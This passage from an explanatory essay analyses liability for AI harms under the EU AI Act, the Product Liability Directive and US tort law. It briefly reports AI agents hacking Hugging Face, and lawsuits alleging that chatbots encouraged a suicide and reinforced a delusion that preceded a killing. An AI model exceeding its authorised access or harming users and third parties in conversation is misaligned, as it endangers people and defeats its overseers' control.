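The EU AI Act places heavy duties on suppliers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Whether such a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as described by the supplier, so the supplier can classify it without knowing what any customer does with it.

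The Act separately requires the supplier of a high-risk system to assess and reduce the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the company tells recruiters to read every application. If it can expect busy recruiters to reject everyone below the top ten without reading their applications, it has to plan for that, even if it never learns of a recruiter doing so.

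However, this duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk. The supplier of a general chatbot could easily foresee recruiters pasting CVs into it, yet argue that the high-risk rules don't apply because the chatbot was never intended for ranking applicants.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

In May 2026 the European Commission proposed an interpretation that would defeat this argument in many cases. Paragraph 12 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers systems that suppliers present as broadly applicable. If the supplier's materials for such a system "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the intended purpose would include those uses and the system would be high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service would not prevent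 this classification if the supplier's examples or marketing promote the banned use.

A company might advertise an assistant to "every team, from sales to human resources", with a film of a manager shortlisting candidates, while its terms of service forbid use in recruitment. Under paragraph 12 the assistant would be high-risk despite the ban. If the company dropped the film and stated the ban in its advertisements, instructions and contracts, it would have a good case that the assistant was not high-risk. A recruiter who then used the assistant to rank applicants would be changing its purpose, and would take on the supplier's duties under Article 25 of the Act.

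The law firm DLA Piper concludes in its commentary *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) that paragraph 12 of the guidelines effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems. Many lawyers had assumed that the user of a general-purpose system defines its purpose. The firm adds that many suppliers explicitly advertise uses in recruitment and public-sector decision-making.

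Industry objected with an argument it had also made while lobbying on the Act in 2022 and 2023. BSA, a software association, argued in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that suppliers may lack "effective control/visibility" over specific uses, and that the business choosing a high-risk use should be responsible for it. In September, BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) went further, arguing that no supplier can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use, so the draft would replace a test of intended purpose with a test of capability. Other business groups warned that the draft would extend to general-purpose AI, as Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*.

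In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, replies that the industry argument attacks a straw man because a supplier can stay out of the high-risk category by genuinely limiting high-risk uses. Developers have already trained their models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so they can restrict other uses too. A supplier unwilling to do this can meet the high-risk requirements instead.

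Paragraph 12 requires suppliers to describe limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all their materials and does not mention technical barriers, so both sides seem to read more into it than it contains. BSA is right that nobody can prevent every high-risk use, but on this reading suppliers wouldn't have to. Whether a supplier can observe how its model is used is also largely irrelevant, since it can check its own advertisements. The comparison with bombs is not very helpful either, because a model can recognise a request for a bomb but may not be able to tell a recruiter comparing five CVs from a careers adviser preparing a class.

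BSA's objection to the wording is stronger. The draft describes foreseeable misuse as, by definition, outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later it uses foreseeability to help decide what the intended purpose is. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence on feasible and foreseeable uses. Most of paragraph 12 would remain, because a supplier that marketed its system for everything would still have to exclude high-risk uses consistently. BSA's request for examples of sufficient contractual limits is also reasonable, because paragraph 12 gives none.

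The association's complaint about components is stronger. According to BSA, a low-risk system could count as high-risk under other paragraphs of the draft because another company has built it into a high-risk one. The Commission has a good reason to look at the combined system, since a company could otherwise escape the rules by splitting a hiring tool into five harmless-looking parts. But if the parts come from five companies, the one that supplies the CV formatter may not know that the other four exist. It didn't choose or advertise the combination, so its inability to see the whole system is a good argument against making it responsible for that system.

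The European Commission had apparently not adopted final guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by early December 2026. Its help page for businesses, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, describes them as a draft awaiting formal adoption. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the digital rights group CDT Europe wants the final version to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the supplier's duties.

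Companies have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the EU's rules on uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The EU postponed these rules partly because the technical standards are late. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

### Models with systemic risk

The high-risk rules would not help the victims of the invoice scam described earlier, because fraud is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply whatever people use the models for. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly what 10,000 modern chips can do in a month.

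Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Only incident reporting depends on something having gone wrong. These duties also cover open-weight models. The Act excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk.

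A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Its signatories agree to monitor their models after release, and many of the methods it suggests do not involve reading customers' conversations. A developer can collect complaints, pay people who find flaws, give outside researchers access, and search software repositories, malware and social media for signs of misuse. Most of these methods also work when people have downloaded the model's weights. For example, a developer can look on Hugging Face for copies of its model with the refusals removed, or read a security firm's report on a virus that uses the model.

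Under the code, a developer that learns its model was involved in a serious incident has two days to report it if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted, five days if there was a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days if someone died. Because the deadline runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement, companies benefit from learning little, as they do under the rules for reporting suspicious purchases of explosives precursors. The code partly makes up for this by expecting developers to look for incidents in outside sources such as police and media reports.

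Each signatory must also decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. If a regulator asks why a company released a model, the company should be able to name the person who accepted the risk and the people who checked that decision.

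A developer that signs the code is not legally presumed to comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Their complaint is reasonable, because a developer's test results have limited value as evidence if nobody else can repeat the tests.

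The code concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Forty scam emails sent by one man would be unlikely to count. The Act therefore has strict rules for systems that rank job applicants and for catastrophic risks, but offers very little to victims of ordinary fraud, who must rely on the general law of compensation.

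### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product must prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given how they will foreseeably use it.

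Proving that an AI model was defective would normally be difficult, because the developer holds the test results. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

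Someone else's crime does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. If a hacker uses a security hole in an AI agent to wipe a family's computer, the family can claim the whole loss from the manufacturer. But misuse alone does not prove a defect, and it is unsettled whether writing scam emails on request makes a model defective.

The invoice scam's victims would probably get no compensation under the directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. They may have another claim under national law.

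Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. This would protect a university group that publishes a model for anyone to use. Courts will have to decide whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services. A business that builds an exempt model into a commercial product is responsible for defects in the model as well as in its own work.

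### Helping a wrongdoer in American law

In the United States, someone harmed by a criminal can sue the criminal's supplier for helping the criminal or for designing or releasing the product carelessly. A claim that the supplier helped depends heavily on what it knew and intended, and three recent Supreme Court cases have made such claims much harder to win.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism law. The companies knew that the group used their services, and the family argued that they had done too little to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that failing to stop the group from using the services was not the same as consciously taking part in the attack.

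In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government made a more specific accusation, that American gun makers knew certain dealers supplied traffickers and kept selling to them through distributors. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, so Mexico had to show that they had knowingly helped to break the law. The court, again unanimous, ruled against Mexico because it had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers assisted, and indifference to what dealers did was not enough.

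Cox, an internet provider, received many thousands of notices identifying accounts used for music piracy and kept serving many of those customers. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). The Court held that a provider is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it knows some of them will infringe. The provider must intend the infringement, which is shown by either encouraging it or offering a service tailored to it.

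These cases involved three different laws, so they don't settle every claim against an AI company. But a developer that knows only that some fraudsters probably use its model is very unlikely to be liable for helping them. Even a developer that monitors its traffic faces less risk from this kind of claim than it might expect, since Cox had far more specific warnings than most developers will ever receive. Looking for misuse is more likely to create liability for negligence, the basis of the American lawsuits by families from Tumbler Ridge.

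### Carelessness in testing, release and safeguards

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the only kind of civil liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Product liability might apply too, but state courts have not clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks judges who see AI as socially useful are unlikely to make developers pay for harm that was not their fault. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, safeguards or monitoring, and only monitoring requires the developer to see what customers do.

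Axios counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. In one from August 2025, the parents of a teenager allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Another, from December 2025, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. The second case is closer to the problem of downstream harm because the victim was not the user.

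The best-known ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The judge also let claims against Google continue, including one that it had supplied a component. As Ramakrishnan notes, the case and four related ones settled in January 2026, so no jury considered how much responsibility an upstream supplier should bear.

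All these cases concern chatbots that a company ran on its own service, so they are a poor guide to what a developer owes people harmed by a model that somebody downloaded.

Victims may find it easier to prove carelessness when the model itself malfunctions. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. Ramakrishnan would similarly let juries find a developer negligent because its model plainly malfunctioned, as when a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide. This would help less with deliberate misuse, because a model that drafts the emails for the invoice scam has done what the user asked.

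Another obstacle is that American negligence law protects people from purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances, so customers who pay a false invoice may have no claim even against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to AI agents that behave in ways that would be illegal for a person, such as defrauding a customer. But the fraudster in the invoice scam is a person, so this extension might not help.

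### State laws and pending bills

Some American states have imposed duties that do not depend on a lawsuit. California's SB 53, which followed a bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, a summary of their risk assessments. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

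A developer has to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that publishes its weights can comply with almost all of the duties, because they mainly concern what it did and wrote before release.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law lets victims sue for a violation. In a lawsuit on other grounds, however, victims could use a developer's published plan as evidence of which dangers it foresaw and which precautions it considered reasonable. SB 53 also includes a finding that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which a lawyer could quote to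 a jury.

Other measures deal with compensation directly. California no longer lets defendants escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and it allows people to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would let people nationwide sue developers under principles borrowed from product liability. Senators introduced it in September 2025, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work.

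State attorneys general can also act under older laws. More than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face.

### How much care is reasonable

American judges often explain reasonable care with a 1947 formula by Learned Hand, who had earlier decided the tugboat case. Under this formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent.

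Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack causing $50 billion of damage. Its experts put the chance of this at 0.05%. For $2 million the developer could run more tests and fix what they find, which would reduce the chance to 0.04%. The reduction is 0.01 percentage points, so the expected saving is

0.0001 × $50 billion = $5 million

A developer would look careless if it declined to spend $2 million to save other people $5 million, even if nobody had yet misused the model or the developer could never see them do it. The estimates would come from tests before release, attacks on similar systems and expert judgement.

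These estimates are the weak part of the argument. The precaution is worth its cost only if it cuts the chance of the attack by more than 0.004 percentage points, or one in 25,000, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether it does. The precaution may also have costs outside the developer's budget. If it made the model refuse legitimate security work worth $4 million to customers, the total cost would be $6 million, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

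Publishing the weights also changes the calculation. If half of the likely attackers could remove the safeguard, the expected saving would fall to $2.5 million, and the precaution would still just be worthwhile. If three-quarters could remove it, the saving would be only $1.25 million, too little to justify the precaution. A court might still ask whether the developer should have taken precautions that are harder to undo, such as filtering the training data or delaying publication.

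A victim who proves carelessness must also prove that it caused the loss, which normally means showing that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Here, the precaution would have prevented only one in five such attacks, since it reduces the chance from 0.05% to 0.04%. A victim could therefore prove that the developer was careless and still lose the case. A developer that understood this would have little financial reason to spend the $2 million.

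### Negligence, strict liability and compulsory insurance

Strict liability would remove this difficulty by making the developer pay for harm its model causes, even if the developer was careful. In the example, the developer would expect to pay $25 million in damages without the extra tests and $20 million with them. It would spend $2 million on the tests to save $5 million, and no court would have to decide whether they were reasonable.

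Liability encourages precautions only if the developer could pay the damages. A company with $10 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution lowers its expected bill from $5 million to $4 million. That $1 million saving is less than the precaution costs, so it is cheaper to take the risk. Only a company with more than $20 billion to lose would have a financial reason to take the precaution.

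Compulsory insurance is meant to deal with this. If the law required $30 billion of cover, an insurer that understood the risk could charge about $3 million less for a model with the precaution. It could also refuse to insure an untested model. The law would still need a rule about who is liable, because an ordinary liability policy pays only when the developer is liable.

| | Negligence | Strict liability | Compulsory insurance |
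|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of causation | A missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm | The model contributed to the harm | Same as under the liability rule, unless a no-fault fund pays |
| Deliberate crime by a user | Liability possible if that kind of crime was foreseeable | Courts reluctant; legislators would probably have to provide for it | Covered only if the policy or the law includes crime |
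| Open models | Court can judge the decision to publish | Developer pays for copies it cannot withdraw | Insurer must set the price without seeing later use |

To find a developer negligent, a court must decide what a careful developer would have done, and the field changes so quickly that there may be no settled practice to compare with. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the best basis for AI liability, accepts that the threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood dangers. An internal test that finds a danger can become the victim's best evidence. Courts could treat a failure to test as careless in itself, but they would need to know which tests were missing. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

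Under strict liability, developers must pay for the harm their models do, but they are not paid for the benefits to other people. Suppose a developer would earn $15 million from a model that is expected to cause $20 million in harm and bring the public another $50 million in benefits. Releasing the model would benefit society overall, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $5 million and would probably withhold it. Under negligence, a careful developer could release it without having to pay for the harm. The problem is most serious for open models, because most of their benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing.

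Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but they have no history of $50 billion losses caused by AI models. One flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of businesses at once, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. American nuclear plants have had to carry insurance since the 1950s, backed by a shared industry fund, so compulsory cover for rare disasters is possible. But AI models are harder to inspect than reactors. An insurer might demand monitoring of a hosted model that customers would find intrusive, and it could inspect only the developer's work before release if the model is downloaded.

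Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that publishing a model for free does not remove the developer's duty to take care. Choi compares the assumption that free publication protects developers from liability to the discredited idea that charities should not have to pay for harm they cause. The argument is persuasive, particularly when the developer is a large company with its own commercial reasons for publishing. Publishing for free may still affect how much care is reasonable, because a court can weigh the public benefits of an open model, such as outside safety research, against its risks.

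Under any of these rules, a victim needs a defendant who can be made to pay. An American who wins a judgment against the Chinese developer of an open model, for example, may be unable to collect. The victim could sue a local business that hosted the model or built a product on it, but that business may have had no part in training the model or deciding to publish it.
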